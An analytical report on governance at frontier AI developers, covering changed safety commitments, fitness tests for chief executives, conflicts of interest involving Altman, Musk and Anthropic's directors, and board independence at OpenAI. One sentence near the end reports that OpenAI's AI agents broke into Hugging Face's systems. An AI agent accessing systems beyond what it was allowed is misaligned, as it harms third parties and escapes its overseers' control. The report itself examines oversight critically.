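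Anthropic published its reasons with the new version. It had hoped in 2023 that governments and competitors would adopt similar rules, but governments had moved slowly. It said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a determined state, without government help. Its main argument was that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic added new duties in exchange, including regular public reports on its models' risks.

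Under the definition above, a leader can change a commitment without breaching integrity if he announces the change before acting on it, as Anthropic did. Anthropic had also never promised to keep the commitment in all circumstances. Its 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, and a 2024 version allowed it to lower safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without comparable protections. OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety framework in April 2025.

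The case against Anthropic is that none of its main reasons for dropping its promise to pause was new. It was already clear in 2023 that competitors might not pause, and a promise to pause has value only if it binds when rivals keep going. Employees chose Anthropic over other laboratories partly because of such promises, and legislators took them as evidence that companies could regulate themselves. A promise dropped once it became hard to keep gave these people less assurance than they thought they had. Outsiders don't know how close Anthropic was to a pause under the old rule. If it was close, the timing of the change would look much worse.

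Timing did count against Anthropic in a smaller case. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer had to stop theft by employees with extensive access to its systems. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It listed the amendment publicly but left little time for objections before the release.

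OpenAI's handling of a computing pledge comes closer to a breach. In July 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The team responsible dissolved in May 2024 and, according to Fortune, had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI could point out that the four years had not run out, but it neither announced that it was dropping the pledge nor explained who would use the remaining capacity.

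The content of a new policy is a poor guide to the integrity of the leaders who wrote it. A change to a commitment becomes a breach if the company hides it, gives a false reason for it, or acts on it before the people who relied on the commitment can respond. Changes that avoid these faults can still be unwise, and if a company makes many of them, people will trust its next promise less.

### How British regulators vet bankers

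Banking supervisors have had to develop procedures for assessing qualities like integrity. Britain adopted its current system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, in 2016 after a parliamentary inquiry found that leading bankers had escaped responsibility for the failures of the financial crisis. A bank cannot appoint a chief executive, or fill certain other senior posts, until the regulators approve the candidate. The regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks.

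The bank must decide that the candidate is "fit and proper" before the regulators make their own judgment. The regulators consider the candidate's honesty, integrity and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. Under honesty, the FCA's handbook lists criminal convictions, adverse court findings, dismissal from a position of trust and lack of candour with regulators. None of these automatically disqualifies a candidate. The bank must collect references covering the past six years and reassess the person every year. Each senior manager also has a written statement of their responsibilities, so that they cannot later shift the blame to a committee.

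Regulators can fine a manager, withdraw their approval or ban them from the industry. In 2018 UK regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had recruited. They found that he had acted without due care but did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. The Financial Conduct Authority later concluded that he had recklessly approved a letter that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It banned him from senior posts in 2023, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

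Staley's first case matches the test about people who report problems. His second concerns candour, though toward a regulator rather than his board. The two cases also show that the procedure is slow. Barclays sent the misleading letter in October 2019, and the tribunal ruled more than three years after Staley had left the bank. There is little evidence on whether the regime makes bankers behave better. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, about 95% of those surveyed thought that it did, but they worked for firms that the PRA supervises.

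American rules for listed companies are much weaker. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose certain events from its executives' past ten years, mainly bankruptcies, criminal convictions and court or regulatory findings. The list does not include an executive's dismissal by a board for lack of candour.

### What the test would ask of an AGI developer's chief executive

A fitness test would begin by establishing who is responsible for which decisions. This is fairly simple at OpenAI and Anthropic. At Alphabet, an assessor would have to find out whether Sundar Pichai, who runs the whole company, or Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, makes the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model.

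The assessor would then collect references from former directors and close colleagues. Altman's would include people who say he misled them and people who say he did not. His dismissal would come up at once. He could answer that the same company had reinstated him after an investigation, and the assessor would ask to see the findings. An oral briefing would be little use, so she would want the messages, the records of the GPT-4 approvals and Altman's explanation of each. He might well pass, but he would at least have had to answer specific questions in writing, which there is no public record of him doing.

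Other chief executives would also have awkward questions to answer. Musk settled fraud charges with the SEC in 2018 over his claim that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. Without admitting or denying the charges, he paid a $20 million fine and gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for at least three years. Amodei would have to explain why Anthropic changed its pause commitment, and show that the reasons it published were the ones its board had discussed.

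To judge competence, the assessor might ask the candidate to explain a recent decision to release a model, including what the tests found, who objected, and what would have changed the outcome. She would ask about private interests instead of applying the banking test of financial soundness, since AI executives are more likely to have investments that could sway their decisions than unpaid debts.

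No American authority can impose such a test, and a government with that power could use it to remove executives who opposed its policies. In early 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models, and a veto over Anthropic's chief executive would have put more pressure on the company. A narrower design would leave the decision to the board and require only that it make a written assessment every year and show it to an outside auditor. That would add little where the chief executive controls the board.

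### Trustworthy people or systems that need no trust

Toner now puts less weight on whether Altman can be trusted. In a November 2026 interview with The Verge's *Decoder* podcast, she said she would "of course" vote the same way again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). But when the host, Nilay Patel, asked about Altman's trustworthiness, she answered that we are in poor shape if our hopes depend on any one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures, and more people with a wider range of views involved in decisions.

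Altman made a similar point in June 2023, when he told Bloomberg that nobody should trust a single person with this technology and that the board's power to dismiss him was important. Five months later the board dismissed him but failed to keep him out. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), Toner and McCauley concluded that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not withstand profit incentives and that governments had to intervene.

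The search for trustworthy leaders may even make matters worse. According to Infobae, after Shamani named Murati, Sutskever, Amodei and Musk, Altman suggested that people leave to build rival laboratories because, with so much at stake, they "only trust themselves". The remark suits Altman because it attributes his critics' doubts about him to their psychology. Still, several of the competing companies exist partly because their founders did not trust someone else to build AGI. If each new founder responds by starting a laboratory under a leader they consider more trustworthy, there will be more laboratories and a faster race.

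Paul Christiano, the safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results", rather than by character. Toner made a compatible point in Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025), naming greater transparency as something that people who disagree about AI policy can support.

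Any system of checks still depends on people to supply its information, a difficulty that Boeing's regulator ran into. If the chief executive filters what a safety committee hears, even an entirely independent committee can approve a dangerous model. Whether integrity can become unnecessary therefore depends on how much of the overseers' information passes through the person they oversee.

In 2022, nearly all the safety information that reached OpenAI's board came through management. Toner discovered the missing GPT-4 approvals because she asked for the paperwork. According to the *New Yorker*, McCauley heard about the India test because an employee took her aside as she was leaving a board meeting. Both discoveries depended on luck or unusual persistence. A board could instead receive safety reviewers' records directly, meet the reviewers without managers present and let outside evaluators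 report to it. It would then rely less on the chief executive's candour and find out sooner if he was not candid.

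## Conflicts of interest: disclosure, recusal and divestment

Boards usually depend on chief executives to disclose their own investments, whereas they can get a model's test results from the people who ran the tests. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman thought he had disclosed too little for them to see how he might profit from OpenAI's deals, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint carried in April 2026.

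A conflict of interest exists when a decision-maker's private interest could affect a decision made for the organisation. The conflict is potential until a decision touches that interest, when it becomes actual. Misconduct requires something more, such as hiding the interest or using one's office to serve it. Altman had invested in Helion, a nuclear fusion start-up, years before he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, so he took the job with a potential conflict. It became actual by late 2022, when he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion. Whether he also committed misconduct depends on what he told the board and how he used his position.

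### Kinds of conflict

The most obvious conflict of interest is a deal between the company and a leader's other business. The leader should want the best price for each side, but may own much more of the other business and so gain if the company gets a worse price.

A leader can also take a business opportunity that belongs to the company. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against Charles Guth, the president of a candy maker, who had used its money and staff to build up Pepsi-Cola for himself. He had to hand over his Pepsi shares. Tesla shareholders made a similar claim in 2024, alleging that Musk had founded xAI to do work that belonged to Tesla and diverted staff and Nvidia chips to it. Musk said Tesla had nowhere to install the chips. SpaceX's shareholders would struggle to bring such a claim because its charter, Fortune (2026) reported, lets Musk run businesses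 that compete directly with it.

People who serve two organisations owe loyalty to both, even if they have no money in either. Altman helped start Merge Labs, a maker of brain-computer interfaces, and sits on its board. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was investing in the company. His spokesperson told the *Journal* that he owns no equity in Merge. Family ties can also create a conflict. In the summer of 2025 Altman proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his husband had invested through what is now the couple's family office. People close to OpenAI later said those talks were no longer active.

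A company can create a conflict of interest through the way it pays its executives. According to Westfield's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), Musk stands to receive a billion SpaceX shares if the company reaches certain market values and builds a "human colony". If delaying a Grok model would lower SpaceX's market value, Musk has a personal reason not to delay it. Other shareholders might share that reason, so company law would not usually treat it as a conflict.

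### How Delaware law treats an interested deal

Company law does not forbid a deal just because a director or officer has an interest in it. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which the legislature rewrote in March 2025, protects such a deal from lawsuits if it meets any one of these conditions:

1. Directors without an interest approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts.
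2. Shareholders without an interest approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
3. It is fair to the company and its shareholders.

If most directors have an interest in a deal, a committee of at least two directors who don't must approve or recommend it. The directors need to know, among other facts, whether the interested person initiated or negotiated the deal. The law therefore allows the board to accept a conflicted chief executive's proposal but requires the chief executive's role to be disclosed.

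Before 2025, section 144 of Delaware's corporation law mainly prevented deals involving conflicts of interest from being automatically void, and judges relied on earlier cases to decide when to review a deal's fairness. The 2025 amendments helped controlling shareholders most. Controllers had generally needed approval from both an independent committee and the other shareholders to avoid a fairness review. Now either is enough, unless the controller is taking the company private. At listed companies, judges must also presume that a director is disinterested if the board has found the director independent under stock-exchange rules, unless a plaintiff presents substantial and specific facts to the contrary.

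Supporters of the amendments wanted to stop companies from leaving Delaware for Texas and Nevada, while critics thought the state was giving up minority shareholders' main protection. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* (2026), rejecting arguments that they took away powers the state constitution gives to Delaware's business court and that they could not apply to earlier deals.

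### OpenAI's contracts with its leaders' companies

Jurors in Musk's lawsuit saw a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, valued as of the end of 2025. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), the largest were $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. Altman had sold his shares in Reddit, another company on the list, by the end of 2025.

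Altman still held a stake in Reddit when OpenAI negotiated a deal for its data in May 2024. His stake had been worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit listed two months earlier. GeekWire reported his testimony that the $200 million deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. The board was to approve the final terms, and others were in the room with him. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", although people usually understand recusal to mean leaving the room.

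Altman's stake in Cerebras, a chip maker, was tiny by comparison. It was worth $3.2 million, or about 0.03% of the $10 billion contract that Musk's lawyer asked him about. Even if the contract had tripled the value of Cerebras, he would have gained about $6 million, which is unlikely to sway someone with $4 billion. Still, a federal judge with a single share in Cerebras would have to step aside from a case about it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year after its restructuring, puts the contract at $20 billion and adds that Brockman and D'Angelo also own shares in Cerebras. Their stakes leave fewer disinterested leaders to question the contract.

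Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board and runs Sierra, a start-up that sells AI customer-service agents to businesses. This is a conflict of interest because OpenAI's prices and its own products for businesses affect what Sierra is worth. The review lists Sierra, one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners", as part of a pattern of self-dealing, but a partnership alone doesn't show that Taylor used his office to get it or received better terms than others. Taylor also leads the board that has to police Altman's conflicts, which is awkward because his own company depends on good relations with OpenAI.

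After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board said it had created an audit committee to review the possible conflicts of directors and officers, and it strengthened its conflict policy. The company has not published the policy, so outsiders can't tell whether the Reddit arrangement followed it.

### The Helion proposal

Helion's latest funding round is the best test of such a process, because Altman himself proposed that OpenAI invest and enough figures are public to work out what he stood to gain. Under his proposal, OpenAI would have put about $500 million into a round expected to reach $1 billion. The round would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in the previous round in January 2025.

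Altman confirmed in court that he owns roughly a third of Helion. The exact value given there, about $1.65 billion, implies a share of 31% at the old valuation. If the $35 billion included the new money, the existing shares would have been worth $34 billion, and his gain would have been:

0.31 × ($34 billion − $5.4 billion) ≈ $8.9 billion

Altman's stake in Helion would have been worth more than $10 billion. OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of the company for its $500 million. Altman's stake would have risen on paper by almost $18 for each dollar OpenAI invested, though other investors would have supplied half of the round.

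Helion has no revenue, and Altman could hardly have turned his paper gain into cash by selling a third of the company at that price. But he has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a credit line from JPMorgan, so a higher valuation could be useful to him even without a sale. The investment may also have made sense for OpenAI, which needs enormous amounts of electricity. However, some of the staff who considered it doubted Helion's technology, and Helion had missed its 2024 target of producing more electricity than it consumed.

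OpenAI refused to invest in Helion. Helion then sought $250 million at a $15 billion valuation, with Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, set to lead the round. At that valuation, Altman's stake would be worth about $4.5 billion. OpenAI did sign a contract giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, equal to the output of about 25 Hoover Dams, and Helion cited the contract to investors while raising money. Such an option may cost OpenAI little but can greatly help a start-up with no revenue.

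Altman says he consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer asked what that meant, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". This kind of recusal leaves the decision to people who don't profit from the deal, but it doesn't restrict his role in the earlier steps. Altman testified that he vouched for Helion to OpenAI's board in 2022, and he also proposed the 2026 investment, which brought Helion to the attention of OpenAI's staff ahead of its rivals.

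The employees who assess such a proposal also work for the man who made it. Some of them avoided a Slack channel about the Helion investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. It is also unclear who should take over from Altman. Brockman, the president, would be a natural choice, but he holds a percentage of Altman's family fund and stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed, according to the House Oversight Committee's (2026) letter to Altman.

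Altman can also exert influence outside OpenAI's own decisions. While SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to join Helion's January 2025 round, and it did. SoftBank may have liked Helion on its merits, but it also had a strong reason to please Altman, and he could not have removed that reason by recusing himself inside OpenAI.

A Delaware court considered a similar problem after Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar company, in 2016. Musk was the largest shareholder of both companies and recused himself from some of the Tesla board's votes, but he repeatedly pitched the deal to the directors and spoke with Tesla's bankers. In 2022, the court found him "more involved in the process than a conflicted fiduciary should be" but ruled in his favor because it found the price fair.

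A federal criminal statute bars officials with a financial interest in a matter from recommending or advising on it, as well as deciding it. If OpenAI had such a rule, Altman could not have proposed Helion, although a colleague who believed in fusion could have. A strict version would be hard to follow. Altman testified that "a huge percentage" of his time goes to securing energy and computing, and he would also have had to stay out of talks with Helion's rivals.

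OpenAI rejected the investment, which counts in favour of its process because employees and directors said no to the chief executive. But this is only one case, and OpenAI was cutting back on side projects at the time, so it might have rejected a fusion investment no matter who proposed it.

### Musk's companies

Musk has interests on several sides of SpaceX's contracts. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, in a deal that reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so he had more influence than anyone else over each shareholder group's stake in the combined company. Tesla had put $2 billion into xAI and ended up with nearly 19 million SpaceX shares, according to Invezz's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026).

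SpaceX and xAI also bought about $650 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, including $506 million of Megapack batteries for xAI. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) reports that SpaceX's own purchases from Tesla rose from $4 million in 2024 to $144 million in 2025. About $131 million of that went on Cybertrucks at the suggested retail price. A published price is easy to check and rules out a secret premium, but a customer spending that much would normally ask for a discount.

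SpaceX disclosed more than $20 billion of obligations under AI equipment leases involving Valor Equity Partners, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, has an interest in these leases and sits on SpaceX's board. He could recuse himself from voting on them, but the vote would be less of a safeguard because Musk controls SpaceX and the remaining directors owe him their seats.

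Musk's supporters could argue that his companies gain from sharing suppliers and technology, and that the filing lets investors see the dealings before they buy. Much of this is true, and SpaceX has disclosed far more about its internal dealings than OpenAI has. Investors who dislike these dealings can avoid the shares, but the people affected by xAI's models don't have that choice.

### Anthropic's relatives, directors and suppliers

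Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, would lead the board's discussion if it considered dismissing her brother, the chief executive. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, joined the company in January 2025 to work on its safety strategy (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). He has said that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who used to work at OpenAI. An employee who thinks the safety strategy is wrong may hesitate to criticise the chair's husband, even though these ties are public and a couple who agree about AI safety may simply want to work at the same company. Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, would be better placed to hear such complaints or to run a review of the chief executive.

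Hastings also had an interest in the share offering. A donor-advised fund he set up told Anthropic it might buy up to $300 million of shares at the offering price, according to Financial Express. Another director, Christopher Liddell, and his wife considered buying up to $3 million. Directors have some say over the price of an offering, and buyers want it low. *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026) gives the price as $83, and trading opened at $111.50. If Hastings's fund bought the full amount, it had gained about $100 million when trading opened. The money in a donor-advised fund can go only to charity, so he would not have become richer.

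Yasmin Razavi, another director, is a general partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic shares. She owes loyalty both to Anthropic and to Spark's investors, who may want to sell at a time that does not suit Anthropic. She says she has no ownership interest in the funds' shares, but she still has a duty to the funds' investors.

The companies that supply Anthropic's computing power are also among its largest owners. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $269 billion with the three, whether or not it uses the capacity, and it earned 48% of its revenue through them in the first half of 2026. It expected Amazon to hold 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the offering, according to EconoTimes'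 *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

To limit conflicts of interest, Anthropic gives strategic partners non-voting shares, according to its *Form S-1*. Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer, according to NDTV Profit. This stops a supplier from voting on its own contract, but the supplier can still press for growth through the terms of its financing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Amazon would release up to $15 billion in steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If a safety problem forced Anthropic to withdraw a model for months, it could lose revenue and put some of this funding at risk. Every director would feel that pressure, including those with no private interest.

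### The inquiries into Altman's holdings

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, its audit committee's records and a briefing, all by 22 May. He wanted to know whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they have invested in. The Helion case only partly matches that concern, because the money would have come from OpenAI's for-profit company. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of that company, so it would have borne about $130 million of the loss if the whole $500 million had been lost.

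Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before its expected share offering. They were worried about state pension funds and small investors because they would own OpenAI through index funds without choosing to, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. The SEC declined to comment.

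Both requests relied on the *Journal*'s reporting and arrived during Musk's trial against OpenAI. Comer had supported Musk's work on the Department of Government Efficiency, as Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO* pointed out. That is a reason to doubt the motives behind the requests, but it doesn't make the questions bad, since a Democrat or an ordinary shareholder could have asked the same ones.

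If OpenAI went public, the SEC would require it to report transactions of more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a close relative of either has a material interest, and to describe how it reviews them. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's IPO filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's portfolio. OpenAI has since ruled out listing in 2026, citing safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

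The rule also has a gap, because owning less than 10% of the other company normally does not count as a material interest. Altman's third of Helion would count, but not his $633 million stake in Stripe, which investors value at more than $100 billion.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it does | What it costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Private disclosure | Lets the board see the interest | Cheap, but outsiders can't check whether the board acts on it |
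| Public disclosure | Lets investors, staff and reporters see it too | Costs privacy and may reveal contract terms; the interest remains |
| Recusal | Removes the person's vote | Loses their knowledge; they can still propose deals and influence staff |
| Approval by disinterested directors | Gives the decision to people who can refuse | Takes time and outside advice; fails if they depend on the leader |
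| Blind trust or divestment | Can end the financial interest | May mean taxes and a sale at a bad price; deters some candidates |
| Prohibition | Prevents the conflict from arising | Rules out some good suppliers and investments |

A blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are, suits a portfolio of ordinary shares. It would do little to resolve the conflict created by Altman's stake in Helion, because he would know that he still owned a third of the company unless the trustee sold the stake. Giving shares away doesn't always end a leader's interest. Dario Amodei can still vote about 4.6 million Anthropic shares that belong to donor-advised funds.

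The United States government has long experience with divestment and lets many officials defer the tax on assets they must sell to take office. Henry Paulson sold about $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares when he became Treasury secretary in 2006. In 2022 the Federal Reserve went further and barred its senior officials from buying individual stocks, after critics attacked several of them for trading during the pandemic. Officials accept such rules because they serve for a few years and the tax relief is generous, but neither reason applies to founders.

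The right remedy depends on how much the interest matters to the person and how often it comes up. Public disclosure and a proper recusal would have been enough for Altman's shares in Cerebras. Helion made up about two-fifths of his estimated wealth, and he spends much of his working time on energy, so a recusal could never cover all the relevant decisions. He could have sold most of the stake, or OpenAI could have refused to deal with Helion while he held it. Either would have been expensive, and refusing might have lost OpenAI a promising source of power. But OpenAI would have lost little by refusing in 2026, when fusion electricity was still years away at best.

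### Whether a chief executive should own shares

Altman holds no shares in OpenAI directly, though he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His salary was $66,000 in 2024. He has come to regret this. In November 2026 he told Shamani that it had been a mistake and had confused people, Infobae reported, and he called it a "big trust-destroying thing" in an interview with *Vanity Fair*. Brockman had urged him to take equity, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*

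The usual argument for equity is that it ties a leader's wealth to the company's success. For this reason, boards of listed companies typically pay chief executives in shares and bar them from large outside stakes. Altman's case supports this argument because he had no shares in OpenAI, but his wealth was in other companies, some of which could gain from OpenAI's decisions. Outsiders had no filings in which to look up his holdings.

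Equity in an AGI developer also creates a conflict of interest, and it may be the more dangerous kind. WTOP (2026) reported that Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he said he had put none of his own money into the company. Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold about $280 million of shares in the offering and kept shares worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. If delaying a dangerous model cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, each of them would lose about $2 billion. Under Delaware law, owning shares in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give its directors a conflict of interest when they weigh profit against its public purpose.

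Giving executives equity can do little to prevent disaster, as banks showed in the 2008 crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and found some evidence that they did worse. An executive who thinks like a shareholder will also accept risks whose worst harms fall on others. Executives can also cash out early. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively between 2000 and 2008.

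Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, quotes Altman's answer to what would happen if the price dropped after a listing: "then it falls". That is easier for him to say while he holds no shares in OpenAI. Whether OpenAI grants him shares before it lists will matter less than the terms of the grant. If he could not sell them until several years after leaving, he would lose money from a disaster under his leadership even if it came to light late. A cap on the grant's value would reduce his incentive to hurry, and OpenAI could require him to sell his stakes in its suppliers as a condition. He might refuse, since his stake in Helion could be worth more to him than anything the board would offer under a cap. A high salary and no shares anywhere in the industry would be simpler, but few founders would accept those terms.

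## Board independence: independent of whom

Recusal only helps if the directors who stay in the room can refuse their leader. Companies call such people independent directors, but the label means little until someone says which tie the director is free of. Four kinds of tie matter at an AGI developer. A director can be independent of:

- management, if she does not work for the chief executive or depend on him for money;
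- investors, if she neither owns a large stake nor works for a fund that does;
- the founders, if she does not owe them her seat or her career and is not a close friend;
- a sister organisation, if she does not also serve another body with different duties, such as the company that her nonprofit oversees.

Many directors are independent in one of these senses but not in another. Anthropic director Yasmin Razavi does not work for the company, but her venture capital firm's funds own shares in it. An outside director of Meta may own no shares and still need Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board. When a company describes its board as "majority independent", it is usually relying on the stock exchanges' definition, which mainly covers independence from management.

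### What the stock exchanges check

Under Nasdaq's rule, a director counts as independent only if the board decides that she has no relationship that would interfere with her independent judgment. Certain ties also rule her out, whatever the board thinks. She cannot have worked for the company in the past three years, or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, apart from her fees as a director. She cannot be a close relative of a recent executive. She also cannot run or control a business whose payments to or from the company exceed 5% of the recipient's annual revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. The New York Stock Exchange has a similar rule, but its limit on these payments is 2% or $1 million.

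Neither exchange treats share ownership alone as disqualifying a director from being independent. The New York exchange explains in its commentary that this is because its concern is independence from management. Federal rules are stricter for the audit committee, whose members cannot be affiliates of the company. However, the SEC presumes that someone who owns 10% of the shares or less is not an affiliate. The same rules exempt a director whose only tie is a seat on the boards of both the company and an affiliate, such as its parent.

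| Independent of | Does Nasdaq's rule cover it? | Someone who could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Mostly | A director who hopes for a job at the company |
| Investors | Only on the audit committee, and only for large holders | A partner in a fund that owns shares |
| Founders | Only through employment, family or business ties | A founder's old friend |
| A sister organisation | No | A director of both a nonprofit and the company it controls |

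Directors sometimes get jobs at the companies they oversee. Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined OpenAI's board in March 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and became a senior executive there the following year. Dina Powell McCormick went from Meta's board to its presidency in January 2026. Neither move shows that the director was lenient with management, but no stock exchange rule covers a job that a director might be offered later.

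Friendship is harder to regulate. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at the hundred largest American companies from 1996 to 2005, such as a shared university, home region or military service. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were when Hwang and Kim also counted social ties. The companies whose boards were independent in both senses paid their chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor results.

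In 2016, Facebook's board asked three outside directors to negotiate with Zuckerberg over a plan to issue non-voting shares, a forerunner of the one Meta adopted in 2026. Messages disclosed in a shareholder lawsuit showed that one of the three, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had texted Zuckerberg advice during the negotiations. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, days before the trial was due to start.

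Delaware judges have considered such ties. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the state's Supreme Court doubted that a director of the games company Zynga could judge its founder impartially, because their families owned a private plane together. But in 2025 Delaware created a presumption in favor of directors who pass the stock exchanges' test, which gives that narrow test more weight.

### OpenAI's two boards

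As of December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them, all except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the board of the company that the Foundation oversees. *OpenAI Report Card* gives the same count, which matches OpenAI's own announcements. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter served on both boards. In July the Foundation appointed David Vélez, who founded the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, to both boards. In September Christiano joined only the Foundation's board.

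Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI presented his appointment to its board in August 2024 as adding expertise in AI safety. Three months earlier, the board had formed its Safety and Security Committee with Altman, the chief executive, as one of its four members (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to review his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Kolter became its chair.

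The restructuring agreements of October 2025 addressed the overlap in slightly different words. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) required at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to be serving only on the Foundation's board within a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who would not serve on the company's board. Christiano clearly satisfies the Delaware version, but he satisfies California's only if "current" means at the deadline rather than at signing. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which suggests a director who was already serving.

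The answer matters little, because directors with seats on both boards can outvote the others either way. If OpenAI had moved an existing director instead of recruiting Christiano, eight of ten Foundation directors would sit on both boards, compared with nine of eleven now. A simple majority of eleven is six, so if Kolter and Christiano wanted the Foundation to replace the company's chair, they would need four votes from people who sit on the company's board with him.

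Both men can at least observe the company's board. The memorandum entitles Kolter to attend every meeting of the board and its committees, and to receive all the information its directors regularly get. Christiano is a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

Critics argue that nine people cannot be relied on to restrain a company they also run. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The group behind *OpenAI Report Card* wrote to California's attorney general in May 2026 that the structure did not sufficiently safeguard independent oversight. The group also thinks OpenAI appointed Christiano for publicity. His appointment came weeks after the company disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI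 did not respond when CalMatters asked what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

Just before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain (2026) still found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive. The coalition also asks whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers and how directors handle conflicts between their two roles. Under the memorandum, directors on both boards must take yearly training on their duties in each role. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer give the training, though a company officer is an odd choice to teach directors when to put the nonprofit first.

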